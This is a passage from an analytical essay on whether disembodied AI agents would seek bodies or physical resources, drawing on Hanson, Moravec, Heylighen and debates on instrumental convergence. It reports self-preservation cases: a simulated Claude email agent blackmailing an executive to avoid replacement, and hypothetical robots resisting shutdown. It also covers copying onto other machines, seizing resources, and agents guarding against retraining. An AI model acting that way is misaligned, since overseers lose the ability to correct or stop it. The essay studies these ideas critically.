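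Distance matters when a model is spread over many chips. Light travels less than 13 centimetres during one tick of Rubin's clock, and a signal takes about 12,000 ticks to go through a kilometre of optical fibre. Capacity also falls with distance. Chips within a rack can exchange 260 terabytes per second, but the rack's links to the outside carry 28.8. The parts of a model that constantly exchange data therefore have to be close together.

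An AI agent can spread its work across distant places more easily than a person can, because a person's organs share a blood supply and have to stay together. The agent can send one copy to search an archive in Singapore and another to write code in Oregon, and the copies need to exchange only short messages. Each copy depends on a compact group of chips, but the groups can be far apart.

### Repair, lifespan and backup

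Organisms repair themselves while they keep working. Skin closes over a cut, and cells throughout the body replace worn-out proteins using material from food. A chip can't regrow a broken wire. At best, it can correct small memory errors and avoid damaged parts, and technicians have to do the rest. According to ServeTheHome, earlier health checks took a server offline for hours, while those on NVIDIA's Rubin run during normal work. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA also removed the cables from the trays that hold the chips, and that assembling a tray now takes five minutes instead of two hours. Both changes make repairs faster, but the repairs still depend on people and a supply of spare parts.

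A digital agent's servers may last only about five years, but the agent can move to new ones. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk about "ems" (short for emulations), which are working software models of particular human brains. He compares robots in general to a car or a house, which can last indefinitely if somebody keeps paying for maintenance. An agent's lifespan therefore depends mostly on economics. It could last for centuries, but it may well last only a few hours. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead owners to delete digital minds often and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware.

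A full copy of an agent includes everything it has learned. Humans have no real counterpart to this, since children inherit genes but not memories. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that an em (an emulated human brain) could afford to save a copy of itself at least once every five minutes of its own experience. An agent with recent backups in several places loses little if a server burns down. But a backup is useful only while compatible hardware exists, so a disaster that stopped chip production would eventually threaten every copy.

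### Reproduction and the speed of factories

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in warm, rich broth. Each cell takes in sugar, salts and other simple compounds from the broth and builds a second set of everything it needs, including the machinery that copies its DNA and makes its proteins.

Software can be copied about as quickly, at 15 minutes for a one-terabyte file, but only "provided computer hardware is available", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. A Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA's rack design alone involves more than 80 partner companies with factories at over 350 sites in 30 countries. Those companies rely on mines, chemical plants and makers of specialised machine tools. A bacterium does the equivalent manufacturing inside a cell a few thousandths of a millimetre long.

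Software and hardware therefore set two separate limits on the size of an AI population:

N(t) = the smaller of N₀ × 2^(t/τ) and H(t)/h

Here N₀ is the number of agents at the start, τ is the time a population takes to double by copying, H(t) is the hardware available at time t, and h is the hardware each agent uses. Suppose one agent copies itself every 15 minutes, every copy does the same, and all of them can use any machine. The population would reach a million after five hours. After six and a half hours it would exceed 55 million, the number of agents that could have run on all the electricity data centres used in 2025. Growth would then slow abruptly to the pace at which people add hardware. If hardware grew by 50% a year, as electricity use at AI-focused sites did in 2025, the population would take about 20 months to double.

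The number of AI agents could grow faster if each agent needed less hardware. If the hardware needed per agent fell as quickly as the energy needed for a given AI task, the same chips could support at least ten times as many agents a year later, unless the agents took on harder tasks.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that an economy run by ems would double every few weeks, partly because today's factories take about that long to produce their own mass in goods. The supply of skilled workers now limits growth, since factories can't manufacture them, but ems would remove that limit. However, an average over all factories may not apply to chips, which need some of the most complex production lines in the world. AI workers could shorten the years it now takes to build a memory factory, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and machinery to arrive.

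### Why fast minds fit slow bodies badly

Thinking faster doesn't make a limb move faster. Suppose a mind a thousand times as fast as ours controlled a human-sized robot. An arm movement that took half a second would seem to last more than eight minutes, and a dropped cup would seem to take over seven minutes to fall one metre.

Hanson argues that a body should match the speed of its mind. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that small movable parts of the human body swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and that human reaction times are similar. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but they would take too many resources. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps a million times human speed, so a mind too fast for its body would be an expensive luxury. In the 2012 talk, he gives the rule that an em running 16 times as fast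 as a person should have a body one-sixteenth as tall.

By this rule, a 1.7-metre person would shrink to about 11 centimetres at 16 times human speed and to 1.7 millimetres at a thousand times, which agrees with the millimetre-tall body in *The Age of Em*. The rule works if limbs move at the same speed in metres per second as ours, because a limb a thousand times shorter then completes its swing in a thousandth of the time.

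Real animals don't gain that much speed from being small. A fruit fly is nearly 700 times shorter than a person, but its wings beat about 200 times a second, only some 20 times as fast as a person can shake a hand. This is closer to how a pendulum scales. Its period is proportional to the square root of its length, so a pendulum 700 times shorter swings about 26 times as fast. The fastest known wingbeats, in midges about a millimetre long, are around a thousand per second, while Hanson's rule would require about ten thousand. Engineers might achieve that with stiffer materials and stronger motors. The rule also breaks down at the highest speeds in his talk. At 16 million times human speed, the matching body would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre tall, smaller than nearly all bacteria.

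Hanson's figures for distance hold up better. He argues that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them faster than they can react. The talk gives limits of 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times and one metre at 16 million times, and the book gives 15 kilometres at a thousand times. Each limit matches the distance light can travel out and back in a tenth of a second divided by the em's speed relative to a human. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so in practice the 15 kilometres would be nearer 10.

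The difference in speed gives a fast agent a reason not to confine itself to one large body, but it matters much less to an agent that wants many machines working for it. The rule for body size applies only to a mind that wants to control its body as people control theirs. A commenter on Overcoming Bias defends Hanson's prediction on this ground, calling it conditional on "wanting natural body control". An agent could instead leave the details of each movement to a simple controller, check on it occasionally, and do something else in the meantime. An em may need its own hardware all the time, but when a language model is waiting for a robot arm, its chips can serve other users, and the agent needs only enough memory to store its current state. An agent a thousand times faster than a person could direct hundreds of human-sized robots in turn.

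## Arguments that an AI without a body would not want one

A human-sized body suits a fast mind badly, but a digital agent might still want one, since people put up with slow and awkward things when they want the results enough. Writers on AI have given four further reasons to think an agent would not want a body: AI never evolved the drives that bodies serve, software can simulate whatever a body would feel, money is better spent on more compute than on a robot, and computation may eventually replace most physical activity.

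### No evolved needs

Animals want food, safety and rank because their ancestors had to compete for them. AI systems have no such ancestors, so they should have no such wants, and without those wants they have little use for a body. Neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, made a well-known version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", noting that orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. They were writing about whether AI would try to take over the world, but the same reasoning applies to bodies.

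These examples are about dominance, but even an orangutan that doesn't dominate others has to eat. To show that an AI would also have no bodily needs, one has to explain where needs come from.

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a living thing as constantly rebuilding its own parts, a process called autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"). It dies if it stops taking in food and getting rid of waste. Natural selection has given organisms internal signals that rule out dangerous actions before they do harm. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen calls these signals "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection, which would otherwise have killed the animal. Even a cell membrane is a simple selector of this kind, since it lets food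 in and keeps toxins out. Fear, curiosity and conscious planning came later and serve the same purpose.

A language model produces answers for other people and doesn't produce its own components. If the electricity failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. Users provide its goals, and developers select it for being useful to them. Heylighen concludes that current AI has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. He doesn't think a robot body would change that, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery. If he is right, a company could install an AI in a robot without giving it anything like hunger.

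All this supports premise 1 of the staying-digital claim, that an agent without a body has no bodily needs. But evolution is only one possible source of wants, and training could be another. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about meals, dancing, illness and the sea. Heylighen himself argues that models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and he finds this reassuring.

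The philosopher Maarten Boudry also thinks AI has no evolved drive to survive, but he is less reassured by this. In an essay for Human Progress, he discusses a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and threatened to expose his affair. Boudry calls this role-play, because the scenario was full of cues for blackmail and the model continued the story as a scheming human might. But he accepts that an agent capable of such role-play shouldn't have unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. The same concern applies to bodies, since an agent that was only role-playing a desire for one could still order a robot.

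Tasks can also give an AI goals. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange that followed the 2019 article. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot with "no built-in survival instinct" has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if its only goal is to fetch coffee. Similarly, an agent that manages a farm could have a reason to want a weeding machine even though it doesn't get hungry.

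Heylighen replies to the more extreme versions of this argument that a language model chooses each step because it is plausible given what people have written. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would therefore never suggest making paperclips out of human flesh. That may be so, but buying a tractor is one of the most plausible things a farm manager could do, so if models tend to do what sensible people do, they will sometimes buy machines.

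Heylighen's description also fits some AI systems better than others. He writes that the energy supply "plays no role in the AI's decisions", which is true of an ordinary chatbot. But an iLands agent's token supply affects much of what it does, since it goes dormant when it runs out and emails strangers to earn more. Heylighen warns that agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently might compete with people for electricity, but they wouldn't need to want bodies to do so.

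### Simulation as a substitute

An agent that has learned from human writing to want bodily life might still be satisfied with a simulation. The assumptions are that the agent wants an experience, that the experience depends only on the signals reaching its mind, and that software can supply those signals with fewer resources than a robot can.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec applied this reasoning to human minds moved into computers. He noted that people start to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. He inferred that a human mind would always need the sense of having a body, but that a simulated body would be enough.

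A detailed simulation might need far more storage than the mind inside it, by Moravec's own figures. He estimated that the equivalent of a human brain would fit in 10¹⁵ bits, and that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much. A robot's surroundings are real, so nobody has to simulate them. Moravec's solution was to simulate only the details that the mind would notice.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a society living this way. His "digital people" are detailed computer simulations of human beings in virtual environments. They could live without hunger, disease or violence, and would be "free from material need" except for the computing resources that run them. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, he adds that a simple virtual office with a screen and keyboard would be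 enough for most remote work. Hanson says his ems would also spend their leisure in virtual realities, which are spectacularly comfortable and beautiful, while the physical objects around them look harsh and functional.

Ems and digital people would inherit human wants, so if they could be happy without physical bodies, an AI that never had those wants should do without one even more easily. Moravec gives the example of a chess program, which has no physical or simulated body and no information about what a chessboard looks like.

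But simulation can only replace experiences, such as a meal that might satisfy a simulated appetite. Metal would still have to come from a physical mine. Hanson and Karnofsky both include physical work in their accounts of digital minds. Hanson told Gizmodo that some ems would assemble or clean things, using robot bodies suited to their tasks. Karnofsky's digital people build more computers in the real world and look for new sources of raw materials and energy.

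Karnofsky divides the production of computing power into raw materials, research and development, manufacturing, and energy. He thinks digital people could do the research entirely in software. For the rest they would need mines, factories and solar panels, which they could run with robots. If their population grew enough, they might have to leave the solar system to find enough energy and metal. Such a society would build on an enormous scale even if its members never touched anything physical. Hanson similarly expects cooling pipes to take up about half the volume of an em city, even though ems could spend their leisure time in simulations.

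Simulation can't fully replace observation. Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) predicted that the robots of the 2020s would learn new skills in fast simulations, avoiding "slow and dangerous physicality". But it pointed out that the simulation would need a model of how each kind of object behaves, and somebody has to learn that from real objects. An agent that wants to know when a new alloy will crack can calculate an answer, but if the theory is incomplete, someone has to bend a piece of the metal. That would give the agent a reason to want access to a laboratory, though not necessarily a body of its own.

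### Bodies as a purchase

An agent that needed physical work done might still decide that a body was a waste of money. Robots are slow, can be in only one place at a time, and break. If compute is better on all three counts, an agent that seeks the highest return on its money will buy compute instead.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that a fast mind might partly cope with a slow world by being very small or virtual. Travel would be especially tedious. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a half-hour drive across a city would feel like three weeks. Hanson expects this to encourage ems to make things locally and to strongly discourage them from travelling in space.

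Robots are also harder to redeploy than software. An idle chip can serve a customer almost anywhere, but an idle fruit-picking robot in Ohio is no use to a grower in Spain. If the robot is damaged in a fall, the machine can't be restored from a backup.

Moravec gives another reason why physical skill might be expensive. At the end of the 1960s, when researchers first connected robot arms and cameras to computers, programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec thought this was because our ancestors had been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and we were not very good at it. As long as some of this gap remains, an agent's money will buy more skill in digital work than in physical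 work.

These drawbacks don't all count equally. Slowness matters little if the agent can do other things while the robot moves. The risk of breakage can even be a reason to use robots. A person who goes into a burning building may die, but an agent with a recent backup risks only the price of the robot, so a robot body might be well worth buying for dangerous work.

Prices would also change as agents responded to them. Suppose a dollar spent on compute returns $1.10 from writing software, while a dollar spent on a robot returns $1.02 from picking fruit. Every agent would buy compute at first, but as more did so, software would become cheaper and chips more expensive, while demand for fruit picking would remain. Once the return on compute had fallen to $1.02, the next agent would do equally well with a robot. Bodies may therefore become worth buying as the number of agents grows, even if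 they are a bad purchase for the first million.

Customers might also prefer agents with bodies. Karnofsky notes that digital people might be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that depend on physical ability or on meeting people in person. Kevin Kelly, writing in The Technium, expects AIs with bodies to be more useful to us because they would have more common sense about how the world works. He adds that we maintain them because they are useful. An agent that depends on human customers might therefore get a body because they would pay more for its services.

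An agent might also be able to use robots without buying any. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. They also think a superintelligent AI might not need robots at all if it had a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This supports the view that an agent could do without a body, but the agent would still be acting on the physical world through its assistants.

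### Moravec's order of events

The long-run argument is that intelligent machines will keep finding more efficient ways to use matter and energy, until the most valuable use of almost any piece of matter is computation. Physical activity will then dwindle, and minds will live as software among other software.

*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes such a world. Its inhabitants trade their work for "memory space and computing cycles". Some act as bankers, agents or artists, and those that can't cover their costs shrink and disappear. A human mind that moved into this world would do badly, because it would have to pay for a simulated body and for translating everything it met into sights and sounds. Competition would push it to give up these simulations one by one. Taken alone, this description is very close to the staying-digital claim, since its minds have no bodies and compete for computing.

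But Moravec's story starts with robots:

1. Organisations of increasingly intelligent robots spread through space and transform the matter they find there.
2. As their territory grows, less and less of it is undeveloped frontier.
3. Competition then favours those that make better use of the matter they already have.
4. Activity shifts from physical work to computation, until the inhabited part of the universe has become a computer network.

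In the 1995 essay, Moravec calls the expansion "a vigorous physical affair" that leaves behind a world with "less action and more thought". Once neighbouring robots leave one another no room to expand, they turn the inert parts of their bodies into computers. Later, their minds become software that can move between these bodies. Eventually the network becomes so powerful that it overtakes even the robots at the frontier.

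"Less action" is true only as a proportion. Suppose the settled region is a sphere of radius R, and the frontier is its outer layer, with a fixed thickness d. The frontier's share of the total volume is

1 − (1 − d/R)³

The frontier's share of the total falls from 27% when R is ten times d to 3% when R is a hundred times d, but the frontier grows about 110 times larger. The amount of physical work could therefore keep growing for as long as the expansion lasted, even as it became a tiny part of what the machines did.

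Moravec's figures also show why minds that cared only about computing might want a lot of matter. He puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system could hold 10³⁰ simulated cities of a million people each. A mind that wanted as much computing as possible would have a reason to take apart any planet it could reach. In the 1995 essay, Earth is not spared: the robots that guard it are "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance", and humans perhaps continue as simulations.

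Moravec supports the idea that minds in an advanced digital society would have little use for separate bodies. In his account, however, these minds end up using all of the physical world rather than leaving it to us.

Moravec's scenario is speculation about a very distant future, and it assumes that miniaturisation can continue far beyond anything we can build. Some of his nearer predictions have already failed. He expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 and humanlike reasoning in the 2030s, but software agents became capable of advanced reasoning before general-purpose robots were common. The order matters because Moravec's pioneers have bodies from the beginning and never need to decide whether to get them. A digital agent that wanted to settle an asteroid would first have to obtain machines or persuade somebody else to send them.

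### Three test agents

How well these arguments work depends on what an agent wants. One agent might want only to prove theorems, another might want to feel rain, and a third might want nothing beyond its current task.

The theorem prover best supports the view that an agent would never want a body. It has no evolved needs or interest in sensations, and it can prove theorems without moving or observing anything. Like Moravec's chess program, it doesn't even need a simulated body. But it can always use more computing. Heylighen notes that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so the number of sequences grows thirtyfold with each extra move. If a prover also had 30 options at each step and tried them all, it would need 30 times as much computing to search one step further. Doubling its hardware would extend its search by only a fifth of a step.

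Real theorem provers ignore most of the unpromising options, but there will always be harder theorems to try. Heylighen argues from this explosion of possibilities that an AI that single-mindedly pursued one goal would be unlikely to achieve it. That may be true, but the AI could still use a lot of electricity even if it failed.

The second agent's needs depend on what it means by feeling rain. If it only wants the sensation, a simulation should be enough. In steady rain, a few dozen drops land on a standing person each second, and simulating those light touches takes very little computing compared with running a mind. But if the agent wants real rain to fall on it, it needs a machine with touch sensors, outdoors in wet weather.

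Heylighen would say that even this isn't enough, because he thinks feelings require a living process that the experience can help or harm. If he is right, the agent would need something more like an organism than a robot. Telling the agent that a body was a bad investment wouldn't help, because it wants the rain for its own sake, as people want holidays.

Whether an agent wants a body tells us little about how much it would compete with people for resources. An agent that proves theorems would never want a body, but it could find a use for every chip in the world. An agent that wants to feel rain might need one robot for an afternoon, and so would compete with people very little.

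LeCun had the third kind of agent in mind when he replied to Russell. He wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. Boudry makes a similar point about chess programs, which don't resist being switched off even when one move from winning. He recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that are always subject to further instructions.

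An agent like this would have no lasting desire for a body, but a task might still require one. It needs only software to write a memo, and it could get someone a coffee by ordering from a café and having a courier deliver it. If its task was to keep a field free of weeds for ten years, it might well buy a machine, and it would have a reason to maintain it for that long. If a company gave its agents thousands of short physical jobs, one after another, robots would be in constant use even though no agent wanted one for more than a few minutes.

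Boudry's recommendation also depends on people following it. LeCun thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell replied that companies already gave powerful systems the wrong goals, and cited Facebook, which had maximised clicks for years before changing course. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the exchange, worried that a single foolish or greedy person could release a dangerous system.

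## Why an AI might seek physical resources without wanting a body

Premise 2 of the staying-digital claim, that an agent acquires a body only to meet a need or goal, is hard to dispute, but it applies only to bodies. An agent can own a copper mine or a power station without controlling any of the machines there. Even if premise 2 holds for every AI, some could still spend most of their money on metal, land and electricity.

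The theorem-proving agent, which can always use more computing power, might rent chips as it needs them or try to secure its own supply. The choice depends on how far ahead it plans, what could go wrong, and how much computing power it wants.

### Mines, satellites and silage

In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another web page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can use something without wanting it for its own sake. Our ancestors lived on the surface and evolved no special feelings about what lies a hundred metres underground, but we dig enormous pit mines because we want things made of metal. We also put satellites into orbit to carry internet data, and we make silage (fermented grass), which we don't eat, to feed cattle that we do. We didn't need an inborn love of copper or factories to see that they were useful. Yudkowsky and Soares infer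 that an AI with no interest in the physical world would still value matter and energy, because it could use them to make more computing hardware, cool its processors, or launch probes to collect more of both.

The mining analogy works well against the idea that an agent uses only what it cares about, but it is weaker as a prediction about any particular agent. Most people who use copper never think of buying a mine, because they can buy a phone and leave the mining to someone else. An agent that rents chips can do the same. People have also dug so many mines partly because they want so many things, and an AI with one modest goal might stop much sooner.

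### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, not an urge or a feeling.

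In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it could play no more chess. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The resources he listed were space, time, free energy and matter, which would help with almost any goal.

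Real chess programs do none of this, as Boudry pointed out. But a chess program chooses only between moves on the board, while Omohundro's robot chooses between actions in the world, such as getting a faster computer. The argument therefore applies more to systems with more options, and an agent with an email account and some money already has many that a chess program lacks.

In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some instrumental goals would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. If he is right, we can partly predict what an AI will do without knowing its final goals.

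*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the part about resources in a simple form. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and Π₂ the set it could carry out with some extra resource. If Π₂ includes everything in Π₁, then

value of the best plan in Π₂ ≥ value of the best plan in Π₁

because the agent can always ignore its new options. This is certain, but only if the resource is free and the old plans remain as good as before. In practice, acquiring a resource takes time and may change how others behave. An agent that buys a power station has less money left for chips, and it may attract the attention of a regulator.

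### A region the agent does not care about

Some writers have replied that a powerful AI would simply leave us alone, since it wouldn't care about us and could find more resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test this reply. It works as follows:

1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state.
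2. The agent has a pool of resources. At each step it divides them among the regions, keeping back any it doesn't need, and takes one action in each region. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there.
3. Each action can change the region's state, and can use up resources or produce new ones, which return to the pool.
4. When the agent stops, it gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores. It follows whichever plan leads to the highest total.

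The agent's total score is U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the agent's score for it. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. For example, an agent that values only computation would be indifferent to a meadow. Resources can be anything that makes new actions possible, including energy, metal, and machines that turn ore into metal.

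Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent invests and at some point produces something extra. Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate more energy than it takes to make them. Suppose the meadow offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can make the investment without disturbing its plans elsewhere. The first theorem is that at least one of the agent's best plans then takes resources from the meadow, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it alone. The second theorem is that all of its best plans do so if those resources would let it reach a higher score elsewhere than it could without them.

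A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the meadow. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst possible states of the meadow. If using the meadow's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than Δ, the agent takes them, because the most it can lose in the meadow is Δ.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. A small version has two regions, a data centre and a meadow, with four cells each. Each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the data centre, which starts as 0000, and doesn't care about the meadow, which starts as 1010. If it leaves the meadow alone, it has to burn two of the data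 centre's cells to change the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns the whole meadow, it gets enough energy to turn all four of the data centre's cells into 1s.

Caring about the meadow would not necessarily save it. An agent that also wanted 1s in the meadow would change or burn the 0s there, leaving at most one 0. Someone who liked the meadow's original pattern, 1010, would lose it either way.

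Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that an average square metre of land on Earth receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living things. The one-kilowatt agent described earlier uses 86 million joules a day, so burning everything alive on a square metre would run it for little more than a day, even with perfect efficiency. At the yields given earlier, a square metre of solar farm would supply as much energy as that burning in four to eight months and would then keep producing. An agent that wanted energy would therefore probably value the meadow more as a site for panels than as fuel, though the meadow could be lost either way.

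In the model, an agent that can gather resources both on Earth and in space will do so, unless taking them from Earth would use up more than it yields. The far greater supply of energy in space is therefore not enough to keep the agent from using Earth's. But the exception could matter for a long time. While all of the agent's equipment is busy on better sites, moving some of it to the meadow would lose more than it gained. The meadow becomes worth using only when the agent has equipment to spare.

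### What the theorems leave out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument depends mostly on its assumptions. They say their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find them trivial.

The model's agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful system that approximated this would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they accept that they can't tell from their model when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so burning a forest never changes the weather at the data centre. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, so damage to it, or resistance and competition from others, enters the model only if somebody writes it into the rules for a region.

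Two further simplifications favour accumulating resources, which in reality takes time and sometimes fails. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by gathering resources for a thousand steps before it does anything it values. Every action also has a certain result, so a plan to gain resources never fails.

### When investing beats spending

Suppose an agent values only computation and can afford 100 units of it. If it spends everything now, it gets 100 units. It could instead invest in power plants and chips that earn 10% a year after wear and replacement, put the earnings back into more of the same, and do all its computing at the end. After 20 years it would have

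100 × 1.10²⁰ ≈ 673 units.

A million of the one-kilowatt agents would need a gigawatt. If the original 100 units needed that much, the final 673 would need nearly seven gigawatts, assuming no gain in efficiency. An agent that cared about nothing physical would still have built large-scale industrial infrastructure.

Now suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that it loses everything, perhaps because its owner shuts it down or a government seizes its plants. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so its expected yield is

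673 × 0.85²⁰ ≈ 26 units.

It would do much better to spend its 100 units at once. In general, if r is the yearly return, p is the yearly risk of losing everything and T is the number of years, the expected yield is

100 × [(1 + r)(1 − p)]ᵀ

and investing pays only if (1 + r)(1 − p) is greater than 1. With a 10% return, the risk has to be below about 9.1% a year.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Expected units after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
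|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 161 | 673 |
| 5% | 105 | 125 | 241 |
| 15% | 94 | 71 | 26 |

A longer time horizon magnifies any advantage or disadvantage of investing. An agent that has to finish within a year can gain ten units at most, which might not be worth the trouble of buying a power plant. Over 20 years, the same rate of return makes investment very attractive to an agent that faces no risk.

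The table also shows why self-protection and resource acquisition belong together on Omohundro's list. An agent that reduced its yearly risk from 15% to 5% would raise its expected yield over 20 years from 26 units to 241. So it might spend a lot on backups, guards or lawyers before buying more chips.

A change of goal can have the same effect as losing savings. If developers retrain the agent in year ten to do something else, its savings may go to the new goal instead of the old one. Philosophers disagree about how far a rational agent would try to prevent this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that expected retraining every year, and did nothing to stop it, would have little reason to save for the long term.

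The last factor is the goal's ceiling, the amount beyond which more computing is no use. An agent that needs only the 100 units it starts with gains nothing by investing and may lose everything. If it needs 150 and anything less is worthless, it should invest for five years, by which time it would have 161, and then stop. It should do this even at a 15% yearly risk, because a 44% chance of success is better than none. A ceiling therefore limits how much an agent accumulates, but an agent below its ceiling may take risks that an agent with an open-ended goal would refuse.

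Predictions of conflict often assume that an AI's demand for resources has no limit. Mohseni (2026) states this assumption in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* as the "premise of insatiable goals". Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people. Mohseni thinks that instrumental convergence supports part of this, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but that the growth with capability is a separate assumption.

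### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence predicts much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom too quickly infers what an agent will try to get from what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Some writers make the thesis safer by defining power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. But then we can infer very little from it, because birthday candles would also be useful if an agent could have them without giving anything up, and nobody expects a superintelligent AI to stockpile them.

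To test the thesis itself, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Each possible outcome has a number for how much Sia would like it. The numbers have the same average and are independent, so we can't infer how she feels about one outcome from how she feels about another. She chooses the act with the highest expected number. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If her only options are to buy a power station or not, she is equally likely to do either.

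Gallow does find three biases, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she is more likely to keep her current desires than to change them, which fits badly with the view in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. She also tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one-in-five chance that she will take the first.

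The bias towards later choices seems close to a bias towards gaining resources, though. Money often keeps options open, since an agent that earns $1,000 before deciding what to buy can still buy any of the things it was considering. Gallow accepts that having more choices may overlap with gaining resources in some decisions, but denies that they are the same. For example, Sia might well prefer to play Russian roulette if surviving a round gave her another choice and the safe option ended the game.

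Random desires are also an odd model of the AI systems that people build. Knowing how Sia feels about 600 units of computing would not help us predict how she feels about 673. An agent that a company trains to earn money or prove theorems probably has more orderly preferences, in which more of something is usually better. Gallow grants that this concern is fair, but sets it aside because Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold even when we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow's argument therefore counts against predictions made in complete ignorance of those goals, but much less against the prediction that an agent with a known, open-ended use for computing will want more chips.

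Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom and Gallow. Tarsney also considers agents with random goals, and concludes that power is useful for most of them, with resources as one form of power. But no measure of power can rank every pair of options. An agent choosing between a data centre and a wheat farm of the same price will usually find that each allows some things the other doesn't, and its choice will depend on its goals. So even if we knew that AI agents would seek power, we often couldn't say whether they would seek it in chips, land or money. Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

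*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty with Bostrom's argument, which requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making the goal more likely to be achieved. The paper questions whether existing accounts can support the alarming conclusions. This is less of a problem in the investment example, because the agent's goal is an amount of computing, which we can measure.

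### How much resource-seeking the argument needs

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that resources would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue those resources, and that they will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Each claim is much harder to establish than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people and the law matter too.

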